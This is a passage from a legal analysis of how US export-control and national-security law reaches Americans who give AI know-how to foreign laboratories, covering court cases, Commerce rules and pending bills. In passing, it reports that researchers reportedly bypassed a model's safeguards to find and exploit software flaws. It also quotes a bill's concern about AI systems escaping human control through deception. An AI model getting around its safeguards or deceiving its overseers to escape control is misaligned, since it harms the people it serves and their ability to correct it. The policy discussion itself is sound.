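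The court upheld the system by reading it narrowly. It said the law controlled "the conduct of assisting foreign enterprises to obtain military equipment and related technical expertise." The technical data had to relate significantly and directly to a specific item on the Munitions List. If the information also had peaceful uses, the government had to show that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, of the forbidden military use. The court ordered a new trial because the jury had not heard this narrower reading.

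*Edler* supports the government when the help concerns a weapon. It offers much less support for a control on general-purpose AI, because the court upheld the export rules by interpreting them to cover only military items. Nearly all help with a frontier model has peaceful uses, so under *Edler*'s reasoning the prosecution would need evidence of what the engineer knew about the laboratory's plans. A laboratory that wanted to employ Americans would have a strong incentive to tell them as little as possible about those plans.

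In 2012 the Ninth Circuit again rejected a free-speech challenge to the arms rules, this time from Chi Mak, an engineer who had tried to send submarine technology to China. His case also concerned military technology.

In the encryption cases, the government used the same kind of system against publication. The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms license to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued, and the government later moved most encryption from the arms rules to the Commerce Department's rules.

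In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license, faced no firm deadline, and did not have to answer to a court promptly if they refused. It based these objections on *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision about a state board that censored films. But the Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, and the larger panel never ruled. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the license requirement was constitutional.

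*Bernstein* has no force as precedent, although advocates often cite it as though it had settled that export licenses for code are unconstitutional. Its reasoning could still persuade a future court, and some of the same criticism applies to ITAR. ExecutiveGov reports that the State Department hopes to cut its target for deciding qualifying applications to 50 days, which is still a long time to wait before answering a colleague's question. The ban on court review of what goes on the list would further weaken the government's case, although it would probably not stop a court from hearing a constitutional claim.

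### Why the government won in *Holder*

The Supreme Court found that the material-support law restricted speech but upheld it by six votes to three. The majority accepted the judgment of Congress and the executive that even peaceful help to a terrorist group frees resources for violence and makes the group look legitimate. The dissenters doubted that teaching people to petition the United Nations would have these effects.

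The first half of that reasoning applies fairly well to AI. A method that makes training cheaper works for both weapons models and chatbots, and an engineer who takes over civilian work frees someone else to work on the military project. If judges accepted this argument about lessons in international law, they might accept it more readily about AI.

But *Holder* concerned groups that the government had publicly named as terrorists. A commercial laboratory in Seoul has no comparable record, and Americans have legitimate reasons to work for one. Unlike an export control, the law in *Holder* prohibited the help outright and punished people afterward, so the Court did not have to decide what safeguards a licensing system needs. The decision makes a ban on helping named foreign laboratories much easier to defend than a rule requiring all AI researchers to ask permission before advising any foreigner.

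### Publishing to everyone and working for one client

The majority in *Holder* stressed that people could still say anything they liked about the two organizations if they spoke independently. The law covered only help given to a designated group, under its direction, or in coordination with it. The Court said it was not suggesting that a ban on independent speech would be constitutional, even if the speech benefited terrorists.

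The Justice Department had made a similar distinction for ITAR in 1981. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the government on the law, told the State Department it could require licenses from people who had an arrangement to help a foreign enterprise with listed arms. The office thought the requirement would be much harder to defend if applied to people with no connection to such an enterprise, such as scientists speaking at a conference.

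There is a sound reason to treat publication and private advice differently. When a researcher publishes a paper, her fellow citizens can read, criticize and use it, and the government could not keep it from one foreign laboratory without also keeping it from them. Private advice reaches only the client. The client also learns more than it could from the paper, because it can describe its own problem and ask what to do next.

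Publishing therefore has by far the best constitutional protection of the engineer's four choices. The dual-use rules already exempt published research, and the payment and solicitation conditions the State Department considered in 2024 would spare most authors too. This leaves a gap in the control, because a paper may help a foreign laboratory more than a mediocre consultant would. Lawmakers would find that gap very hard to close under the First Amendment.

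Some AI work fits neither description. Suppose the engineer fixes a fault in a free software library because a foreign laboratory reported it and asked for a fix, which everyone can then use. Or suppose she writes a public paper with the laboratory's staff and discusses their unpublished results with them every week. The paper is publication, but the weekly meetings look like service to a client, and a rule based on coordination would probably cover them. The software fix is harder to classify, and a researcher could not be confident of the answer without asking a lawyer.

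### What the courts have not decided

No appeals court has ruled on a license requirement for advice about general-purpose AI. The outcome would depend partly on how the law was written. A law that named the foreign laboratories, required proof that the defendant knew whom she was helping, set a short deadline for licensing decisions and allowed a quick appeal would avoid most of the problems raised in *Bernstein*. A law that covered anyone "indirectly" assisting frontier AI would also be open to challenge for vagueness.

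It is also unclear how courts would treat model weights. Junger won protection for source code because people read and write it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a file of weights that way, so the government would have a stronger argument that sending one is conduct rather than speech. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a judge might regard this as part of scientific debate.

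Courts would also consider the evidence of danger. Judges defer to the government on national security, but in *Holder* they had specific findings by Congress and a sworn statement from the State Department about the effects of support for terrorists. Congress has made no equivalent finding that private advice to a foreign AI laboratory endangers the country. Making one as part of joining an international agreement to halt frontier research would considerably strengthen the government's case.

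Restricting the engineer's fourth choice, a secret project in the United States with only American colleagues, would go furthest beyond what the courts have approved. ITAR does not cover the project unless foreign persons receive the help. If Congress wrote a new law to cover it, prosecutors could not rely on *Holder* alone, because the Court said in that case that it was not suggesting Congress could extend the same ban to domestic organizations. Prosecutors would do better to rely on a law against the project itself, and could then use the engineer's advice as evidence that she had joined a crime.

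## US-person controls on dual-use technology, and their test on Chinese chipmakers

Section 744.6 of the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations bans support for foreign weapons programs and military intelligence. It covers only a few activities, so Americans can usually tell whether a foreign employer's business is one of them.

The Commerce Department first restricted Americans' activities in this way in 1991, to slow the spread of missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 wrote the restrictions into statute and extended them to cover work for foreign military intelligence services.

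### A closed list of ends

The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* directs the president to control US persons' activities related to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, whole plants for making chemical-weapon ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. The Commerce Department decides how to regulate these six categories, but only Congress can add another, as the ENFORCE Act would do for AI.

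The 2018 act also lets the commerce secretary take other steps needed to carry it out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) shows how Commerce has used that clause. One section of the act named military intelligence services as subject to control, but the section that orders Commerce to require licenses left them out, so the bureau relied on the clause to fill the gap. The clause would be a much weaker basis for a rule on AI development in general, which the act doesn't name at all.

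Commerce has not used all the power it has. In 2024 it expected to propose a rule on Americans' help with foreign maritime nuclear projects, but section 744.6 still had none in August 2026. The eCFR text from that month contains these bans:

| What an American may not support without a license | Where the ban applies |
|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | Every country outside a list of exempt ones |
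| Missiles | Countries on a list of missile concerns, and Cuba |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Everywhere |
| Whole plants for making chemical-weapon ingredients | Every country outside the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their controls on such chemicals |
| Military intelligence services and their work | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and a further group that includes Cuba |

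Commerce denies a license application if the help would make a material contribution to one of the weapons, and it reviews applications to help military intelligence under a presumption of denial.

Commerce's Section 744.6 covers only activities that other agencies do not regulate. An American who wants to help with a Chinese reactor applies to the Department of Energy, and one who wants to train a foreign army applies to the State Department.

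### What counts as support

The rule applies to a narrow list of purposes, but it covers almost any kind of help with them. Its examples of support include employment, financing, storage, transport and negotiation. An accountant who kept the books of a Chinese military intelligence unit, for example, would need a license.

The rule also covers foreign goods. An American in Dubai would need a license to arrange the shipment of a German instrument from Turkey to a chemical-weapons laboratory in another country, even if the instrument had never been in the United States. A companion provision of the U.S. Code expressly authorizes this requirement, even for items that the export laws do not otherwise control.

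Before 2021, the rule covered work only if the American knew that it would "directly assist" a listed use. The bureau replaced this test with a broader one based on support. It also corrected the definition of "use". Under the old text, a weapons use counted only if it involved all six of operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing, so a technician who only did repairs could have argued that the rule did not cover his work.

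Prosecutors have to prove only that the American knew her work might help, not that it did. If her employer had hidden this from her, she could say that she did not know.

Commerce can deal with that excuse by sending an is-informed letter. The deputy assistant secretary for export administration can tell a person that her work could involve support for a listed end use and that she needs a license. The notice can be oral if a signed letter follows within two working days. Commerce can also notify everyone at once through the Federal Register. People who have received no notice must still obey the ordinary bans.

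Individual notices would be a quick way to stop an American from doing a foreign job, but only if the government knew about it. The notices also cannot add end uses to the list, because the person's work must still be capable of supporting one already listed.

Who counts as a US person depends partly on where that person is. The dual-use definition adds "any person in the United States" to the usual categories, as Arnold & Porter's *BIS Publishes FAQs for Export Controls* (2022) notes. An Indian engineer on a work visa in California is therefore a US person until she moves home to Bangalore.

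The exemption for published information and fundamental research also applies to the US-person restrictions. In 2024 the bureau called this its longstanding policy, although section 744.6 states the exemption only for its provisions on chips. The bureau proposed to write the exemption into the definition of support, so that it would expressly cover the weapons and intelligence bans.

### Civilian intelligence and security agencies

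Until December 2022, the last entry on the statutory list was "foreign military intelligence services", which covered the intelligence branches of foreign armies but not civilian agencies such as China's Ministry of State Security. Congress then changed the entry to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services", extending it to foreign armed forces as a whole and to civilian security and intelligence services.

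In July 2024, Commerce proposed rules to use the new power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Restrictions on U.S. Persons' Support for Foreign Military* (2024) calls the law behind them the broadest expansion of the president's export-control authority since the 2018 act. Americans would need a license to support the armed forces of countries under a US arms embargo, or the civilian or military intelligence agencies of more than 40 countries. A companion proposal covered foreign police and security agencies.

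The proposals would also affect some engineers in commercial jobs. One of Commerce's examples is an American who helps an electronics company develop chips that a targeted country's armed forces have ordered.

Two years later, Commerce had not issued final rules, and section 744.6 still covered only military intelligence. On August 25, 2026, three Democratic and three Republican members of Congress asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to finalize the rules. In their letter, published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), they complained that intelligence agencies in many foreign countries could still legally hire consultants in the United States and buy American AI technology to use against Americans.

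The complaint is broadly right about civilian agencies. But the members also wrote that American companies could still legally provide support services to military, security and intelligence users in China. That claim is too broad, because unlicensed support for Chinese military intelligence has been illegal since 2021, as the members acknowledged elsewhere in the letter.

The members asked for final rules stricter than the 2024 drafts. Commerce had proposed to specify the countries of concern. The members instead want a short list of trusted countries that respect human rights and do not spy on the United States, with a license required for work with intelligence or security agencies anywhere else. Foreign surveillance companies would have to swear that they had no such agencies as clients before they could buy from Americans. This would help with the knowledge problem, since American suppliers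 could no longer rely on not having asked who a buyer's clients were.

A Reuters report on the letter, published in *The Straits Times* as *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026), connects the concern to the Emirati hacking case. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Even the stricter rules would not cover an ordinary AI company, because a company that sells a chatbot to the public is not an intelligence service. However, the 2022 amendment probably lets Commerce restrict American help to an AI program that a foreign army or spy agency runs itself, without a new law.

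### The October 2022 chip rule

Commerce's most ambitious use of section 744.6 has been against China's chip industry. In October 2022 it restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) also announced that US persons would need a license to support the development, production or use of chips at certain Chinese factories. The bureau released the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on October 7. The license requirement took effect on October 12, a day before the Federal Register published the rule.

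Chips are not on the statutory list, so Commerce relied on its power to give notice. It informed all US persons at once that certain work connected with making advanced chips in China could involve support for weapons of mass destruction. Commerce presumably reasoned that weapons designers need powerful computers.

That connection is loose because advanced chips also go into phones and many other civilian products. A defendant could point out that Congress authorized controls on activities relating to "specific" weapons, and that nobody at a chip plant can say which weapon a batch of chips will help design. But if courts accepted the connection for chips, Commerce could try a similar argument for AI.

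Americans already needed a license to support Chinese military intelligence before the chip rule. *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms* (Gordon, 2022) was therefore not quite right to call the rule the first time that export controls on China had extended to people. But the chip rule threatened many people in ordinary commercial jobs.

The Wall Street Journal found 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 Chinese chip companies, according to Jeong's *What about US export controls... "At least 43 Americans hold executive positions*. Gordon cites a Nikkei Asia estimate that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals with US citizenship.

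The South China Morning Post reported that most of the American executives it identified were naturalized US citizens born in China who had studied at American universities or worked in the American chip industry. Gerald Yin, for example, worked at Intel and Applied Materials before he founded AMEC, a Shanghai company that makes chipmaking machines, in 2004. US citizens also made up most of the core technical team at Piotech, another Chinese toolmaker. Much of these people's value to their employers lay in their experience, as with the AI engineer who carries no files.

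### Who stopped work

Employers reacted within days. Naura, a Beijing-based maker of chipmaking tools, told its American employees to stop research work immediately. Cao's *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business is 'operating as normal'* cites a Financial Times report that Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of memory chips, also asked its American employees to stop working.

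Foreign suppliers also withdrew staff. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that the American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were pulling staff out of YMTC. ASML, the Dutch company that makes chip-printing machines, told its US-based employees to stop all work with Chinese customers. Asia Times cited a Taiwanese website's report that American engineers working for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, had also begun to leave Chinese plants.

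The evidence about resignations is weaker. Evertiq, an electronics news site, relays a claim by the research firm IDTechEx that American workers reportedly resigned one after another from YMTC, the memory-chip maker CXMT and other Chinese companies. The departure of YMTC's former chief executive, Simon Yang, is not evidence of the rule's effect, because he left that post in September, before the rule came out, and his citizenship was not public.

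AMEC's founder was a US citizen, but the company said in a statement quoted by Cao that its research, production and sales were all normal.

These reports are fairly good evidence that a control on people can interrupt work quickly, even inside companies that the US government cannot directly command. Naura may have wanted to protect its employees from prosecution or to avoid further sanctions. But a secret project would have less reason to take its Americans off the work, because its managers would already be hiding it from the authorities.

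It is harder to tell how much the rule on people caused the suppliers to withdraw. Commerce had also put YMTC on its "unverified list", which restricts a company's purchases of American technology, and Bloomberg could not establish whether the suppliers were responding to that or to something else. The suppliers' employees were in Chinese plants largely to fine-tune machines, and Commerce had also restricted sales of the machines, so some of those employees might have left even without the rule on people.

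### How Commerce narrowed the rule

The restrictions had been in force for 16 days when the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified their scope on October 28, in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022). The guidance said that they did not cover clerical work, such as arranging shipments, or carrying out someone else's decision to approve a shipment. They also did not cover development or production work that was not directly related to supplying or servicing specific items for an advanced Chinese plant. JD Supra's *Just the Facts*, a lawyer's commentary, remarked that this guidance would have been helpful when the rule came out.

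The current regulation takes the same approach. It covers people who authorize or carry out the delivery of certain items to Chinese chip plants, and people who service those items. The items fall outside Commerce's ordinary export controls, as a Chinese-made machine with little American content would.

A US citizen who runs a Chinese maker of chipmaking tools needs a license to approve the sale of one of its machines to a plant that makes advanced chips, but his American assistant doesn't need one to book the truck. An American engineer who designs the next model in the company's own laboratory apparently doesn't need one either, because she isn't delivering or servicing anything. If so, Naura went further than it had to when it stopped its American employees from doing research.

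The chip rule therefore controls much less know-how than early headlines suggested. An American employee of a Chinese chip plant might look at the data on a faulty batch and suggest heating the wafers for longer, which is the same kind of help the AI engineer gave when she rescued the failing training run. Since October 2022, Commerce's explanation of the rule has seemed to leave such advice uncontrolled, unless it is part of servicing a machine or passes on technology that the rule covers.

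Section 744.6 forbids US persons from doing almost any work that they know may help foreign weapons programs or military intelligence. When Commerce extended the section to Chinese chipmaking, a largely civilian industry, it soon narrowed the new restriction to supplying and repairing particular items. An AI rule modeled on that narrower restriction would stop an American from sending chips to a foreign laboratory, but not from telling the laboratory how to use them.

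The chip rule is stricter than the ordinary bans in one respect. HSF Kramer's *BIS Releases FAQs on the Interim Advanced Computing Rule* (2022) points out that the rule can apply to Americans who do not know that a plant is covered. Under the current text, an American who supplies certain chipmaking items to a Chinese chip plant needs a license if she is unsure whether the plant makes advanced chips. For some machines, she needs one regardless of what the plant makes. Commerce expects her to check public information, market data and what the customer says about its plans.

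An AI rule could put the burden on the American in the same way. An engineer who was unsure whether a foreign laboratory did frontier work would have to find out or apply for a license. Laboratories would then find it harder to protect their American staff by keeping them ignorant. The rule would also catch honest people, because outsiders often can't tell what an AI laboratory is training, while a chip plant is easier to identify by its size and its known machines.

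Commerce has since relaxed the rule for Americans at companies based in friendly countries. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* describes two rules, in force from November 2023, that changed and expanded the 2022 controls. The current text exempts individuals who work for a company based in the United States or another listed country, unless a company from China or another arms-embargoed country owns most of the employer. The exemption presumably covers ASML's American engineers.

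A freelancer may service a machine in Shanghai without a license if she works for a company from a listed country, but she needs one to do the same job for a Chinese company. The remaining restriction falls mostly on Americans who work for Chinese employers.

### Giving up US citizenship

Because the rule applies to US persons, people can escape it by giving up that status. Pandaily's *Chinese-American Executives of Chinese Semiconductor Makers Face Challenges Amid Restrictions from U.S* cites a lawyer who said Chinese-Americans could avoid the restrictions by renouncing their citizenship or changing the scope of their work. Industry executives replied that nobody could easily renounce their citizenship overnight, because many of those affected had families and property in the United States.

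Yin eventually gave up his US citizenship. According to Yicai Global, AMEC's annual reports listed his nationality as American for 2022, did not disclose it for 2023, and listed it as Chinese for 2024. Hsiao, in *AMEC CEO trades US citizenship for China's chip future*, also relies on the 2024 report. In January 2026, AMEC announced that Yin would sell some of his shares to pay tax due after the change (Li, 2026, *AMEC chairman plans share sale after restoring Chinese citizenship*).

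The chip rule gave Yin an obvious motive, because his company would want to sell its machines to advanced Chinese plants. But AMEC did not disclose his reasons, and he may have had other motives. Caixin Global's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports that AMEC was on an American blacklist of companies with supposed military links until December 2024, when it was removed after taking legal action. Yin's case shows that a rich founder who can regain another nationality can renounce his American one, but not how many other Americans in the industry did the same.

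Someone who lives abroad can avoid section 744.6 fairly well by renouncing US citizenship. The section doesn't stop a former citizen in Shanghai from approving a sale, though the separate controls on American technology still bind him. He also becomes a US person again whenever he visits the United States, so the section applies to any sale he approves while there.

Renouncing citizenship also does not erase offenses that someone committed as a citizen. In practice, the rule is much harder to escape for people who have only ever been American than for their immigrant colleagues. An engineer with only US citizenship and a family in California would have to find another country willing to take her, and might lose the right to live with her family. A permanent resident who has moved abroad can give up his green card and keep the citizenship he already has. A foreign engineer on a work visa only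 has to leave the United States.

### The chip companies afterwards

Tom's Hardware's *China's Top Chip Toolmaker Directs U.S. Engineers to Suspend Work* suggested that restricting American citizens and residents could devastate Chinese chip companies. Early on, shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a major Chinese chipmaker, fell 9.3 percent in three days, and Naura's fell by the daily limit on two consecutive days.

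China's chip industry kept going under the controls. In 2023 the Chinese electronics company Huawei released the Mate60 Pro, a phone with a processor made by SMIC. CSIS, a Washington research institute, described it as Huawei's return to the 5G phone market after years of American controls. AMEC also grew, with revenue of more than 9 billion yuan in 2024, according to Caixin Global.

This later progress does not show that the control on people failed, because the companies might have advanced faster with all their American staff at work. The narrower rule may also have allowed many of those staff to return, in which case the companies did not lose their expertise for long.

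The companies had other help. According to CSIS, China's government reportedly put Huawei, SMIC, AMEC and Naura at the center of a new initiative in March 2023. A person familiar with YMTC told Bloomberg that it could probably keep some production lines running on stockpiled parts. Any harm the companies did suffer may have come mainly from the loss of foreign machines. The early fall in share prices doesn't isolate the effect of the US-person controls either, since investors were reacting to all the new controls together.

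A better test would compare Chinese companies that faced the same limits on buying machines but had employed different numbers of Americans. If those with more Americans fell behind, that would be some evidence that the rule on people mattered. Researchers would need to know who stopped work and for how long. Annual reports can include a chairman's nationality, as AMEC's did, but they are much less likely to cover the engineers on the factory floor.

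## Which AI know-how US law reaches now, and what proposed laws would add

Americans can legally work for most foreign AI laboratories. Sanctions laws forbid most services to a few countries, such as Iran, and section 744.6 forbids work that Americans know may help foreign weapons programs or certain military intelligence services. Beyond that, US law in December 2026 mostly restricts what they can transfer, such as advanced chips and the technology for making them. In January 2025 the Commerce Department tried to extend these restrictions to the weights of the most advanced AI models, but it never enforced the control and has since repealed it.

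### The weights control and its repeal

The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule and had its own entry on Commerce's control list, which Akin Gump gives as 4E091. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual additions and multiplications). One Nvidia H100 chip, running nonstop at its top theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers, would need about 3,200 years to do that many, while 10,000 of them would need about four months.

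The rule had wide exemptions. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that the rule did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also did not cover closed models less powerful than the best open one, so every stronger open release would have removed controls on some closed models. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export closed weights without a license, except to countries under a US arms embargo.

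The control applied to a file, so it did not restrict an engineer who knew how to make a better one. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), came closest to regulating assistance by adding a "red flag" for companies selling computing services that would help train a controlled model for a customer based in certain countries. A red flag is a sign that a seller should look into the customer before going ahead.

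On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. The repeal took another 18 months. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a blog post, reports that in February 2026 BIS sent the White House a rule meant to rescind parts of the framework, then withdrew it in March. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the head of GAO to decide the press release's legal status.

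BIS formalized the repeal in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it filed on November 16 and which took effect three days later. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed entry 4E091 and the provision on foreign-made weights, which was still in the regulations in August.

### Rented computing power

Most of the November rule concerns chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them in data centers in other countries. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows the center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

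The November rule measures computing power by multiplying a chip's top speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The limit is 12 million, which 758 H100s would exceed. Those chips would need more than four years at full theoretical speed to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule applies to data centers much too small for the training runs the weights control was about.

These duties fall on companies that supply the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that they also fall on whoever holds the chips afterward, including foreign data center operators. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote access used to train models for entities in the restricted countries. But the license is still for exporting or transferring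 chips.

An American who runs a data center in Malaysia therefore has to find out who her customers are. The new requirement does not appear to cover an American who logs in from Malaysia to repair a Chinese customer's training run, because she supplies no chips.

Commerce had already issued guidance on AI training in May 2025. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department would warn the public about letting American chips be used to train Chinese models, and Akin Gump describes a policy statement on chips and other goods used for training. Section 744.6 is still the relevant rule for the engineer's own labor.

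### Secret methods and published ones

Much AI know-how is free of export control because it has been published. The exclusions for published information and fundamental research cover papers, software that anyone may download, and open model weights. An engineer who has read a laboratory's published method for keeping training runs stable can explain it to anyone in the world.

But suppose her old company tried the published method, found that it fails in very large models, and kept the finding to itself. Knowledge like this could save a rival months of work. The finding is unpublished, and it is not fundamental research because the company never intended to publish it, so neither exclusion protects an engineer who passes it on.

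That only means the finding can be subject to the regulations. Whether she needs a license depends on how the control list classifies it and where it is going. The list has no general entry for methods of training AI models, and even the control on model weights covered only the trained weights themselves. So she could share the finding with a company in most countries without a license, although her old employer might sue her for revealing a trade secret.

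US export law does more to protect what AI companies know about hardware than what they know about training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the controls on advanced chips extend to the associated technology. Some AI companies design their own chips, and an engineer who has worked on one may well remember controlled technology.

Commerce could narrow the difference by adding unpublished training methods to its control list. Like other technology controls, such an entry would not cover an engineer's judgment, and it would stop applying to a method once somebody published it. AI researchers publish a lot, so the list would need constant revision. Officials would also have to learn the companies' secrets to describe them.

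### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

Commerce's most aggressive use of export law against AI concerned who could use a model. On June 2, 2026, the White House issued an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government certain models before release. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the review was voluntary and could last up to 30 days, and that the order expressly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licensing requirement on one company.

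Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version, with added safeguards, of its more powerful Mythos 5 model. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. On June 12, Commerce sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic then needed a license to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

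According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not block only foreigners in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

On June 26, Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access worldwide. In the meantime, the company had changed its privacy policy to say it might collect users' citizenship and nationality.

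The letter relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for using the second power, but considers it unprecedented for a requirement to cover every foreigner in every country.

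The firm also doubts that a model counts as technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. Another problem is that people who use a model over the internet receive its answers but not the model. BIS had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies widely took to mean that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. BIS still had the opinions on its website.

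The objection about remote use looks the strongest, because Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate remote access to controlled items. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had argued for the bill, which was still not law when BIS issued the November rule on rented chips.

Courts may not settle the matter soon. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the June 12 letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce then lifted the controls, so the case could end without a ruling on the letter unless the court thinks Commerce is likely to reimpose them.

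None of this restricted what Americans could do for foreign laboratories. On June 13, an American engineer at Anthropic could have resigned and taken a job at an AI company in Seoul, as long as she gave nobody there access to the models and released no controlled technology. A Canadian colleague in San Francisco, however, could not lawfully have used a model he had helped build.

The episode suggests how Commerce might try to control know-how in an emergency. If it can declare by letter that a model is controlled technology, it might do the same for a company's unpublished training methods and require a license before the company shares them with a foreigner. Commerce could do this in an afternoon, but a letter to the company would not by itself bind researchers who had already left.

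### The ENFORCE Act

Two bills would go further by controlling Americans' work itself. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the first by 43 votes to 3 in 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. That bill, U.S. Congress' *ENFORCE Act* (2024), would have let the president control US persons' activities, "wherever located", relating to specific "covered" AI systems. The president could have required a license for activities that "may support" the design, development, production or use of such a system, but the bill would not have banned anything by itself.

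A system would have been covered if it performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security. The bill gives examples:

- making it substantially easier to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding software weaknesses automatically, so that attackers can use them against many targets;
- escaping human control through deception.

The definition would have covered systems even if they had safeguards, so Fable 5 would probably have qualified. It would also have covered systems that developers could reasonably expect to have dangerous abilities, for example because similar models had unexpectedly developed them. Commerce would have had a year to write a permanent definition.

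In a fact sheet, the House Foreign Affairs Committee argued that BIS lacked clear authority over AI systems. The committee wrote that an American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a license, and that American researchers could work in Chinese laboratories on systems capable of helping make bioweapons or hack American infrastructure. It said BIS would have "no way" to respond in either case.

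The committee's point about sales is weaker now because Commerce has twice claimed power over advanced models without the bill, first over their weights and then over access to them. However, it abandoned both controls, and no court has confirmed that it has this power.

Section 744.6 already forbids Americans to do work that they know may help a biological weapons program. It does not stop them from improving a general-purpose model that a stranger might later use to design a pathogen. The ENFORCE Act would have allowed Commerce to regulate that work.

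The bill would also have applied to activities that may support a covered system's development, without expressly requiring that a foreigner receive the help. The committee did not emphasize this breadth. Read literally, the bill could have let the government require licenses for a project in Nevada with only American staff. But it would have amended an export control law, whose purposes concern foreign trade and foreign threats, so a court might well have rejected that reading.

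### Senator Hawley's bill

Senator Josh Hawley's S. 321, introduced on January 29, 2025, instead defines the forbidden help by where it goes. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would bar US persons from intentionally doing AI research or development in China, or for or with a Chinese "entity of concern". They could not apply for a license for this work.

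Under the bill, entities of concern would include the Chinese government and any Chinese company, university or research institute, including those in Hong Kong and Macau. They would not need ties to the army or police, although the bill would restrict investment only where such ties exist. An American could therefore own shares in a Hong Kong company that makes AI for reading X-rays, provided the company had no part in China's military program, surveillance or human rights abuses, but could not help write its software.

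The definition of AI is even broader. After several paragraphs about learning and neural networks, it adds any automated system or software that uses computation "to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions" or to interact with people. An American who wrote a table-booking program for a restaurant chain in Shanghai would probably be developing AI under this definition.

The bill would also forbid Americans to transfer information about AI research directly to or from China, with no exception for published work. An American who emailed a colleague at a Chinese university about how to test a model for deception would break the law even if she had already put the test online. Asking for the colleague's results might also be illegal. A separate ban would cover imports of AI technology developed in China, which could make it illegal to download DeepSeek-V3 in the United States.

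Individuals who broke the research ban could be fined up to $1 million and would lose any federal license, contract, grant or public benefit. They would also be ineligible for federal grants and loans for five years. Companies and universities could be fined up to $100 million. The government could also sue for another fine of the same size, for three times any damage it suffered, and for a court order to stop the work.

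S. 321's research ban includes no prison term, unlike the penalties for illegal exports that the bill borrows from existing law. Immigrants could face worse consequences, because the bill would add the offense to immigration law's list of aggravated felonies, for which the government can deport permanent residents.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The Remote Access Security Act would be a poor substitute for either bill because it concerns foreigners' use of controlled items, not what Americans do for foreigners.

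### The engineer's four choices

In this example, the engineer with four possible next moves chooses a Chinese company that develops a powerful general-purpose model for civilian use, and she shares no controlled technology. The middle column describes her situation if the ENFORCE Act had passed, the model counted as a covered system, and Commerce had fully used its new power.

| What she does | Law in December 2026 | ENFORCE Act | S. 321 |
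|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to China and joins the company | No license needed | License needed | Banned |
| Advises it by video from a third country | No license needed | License needed | Banned |
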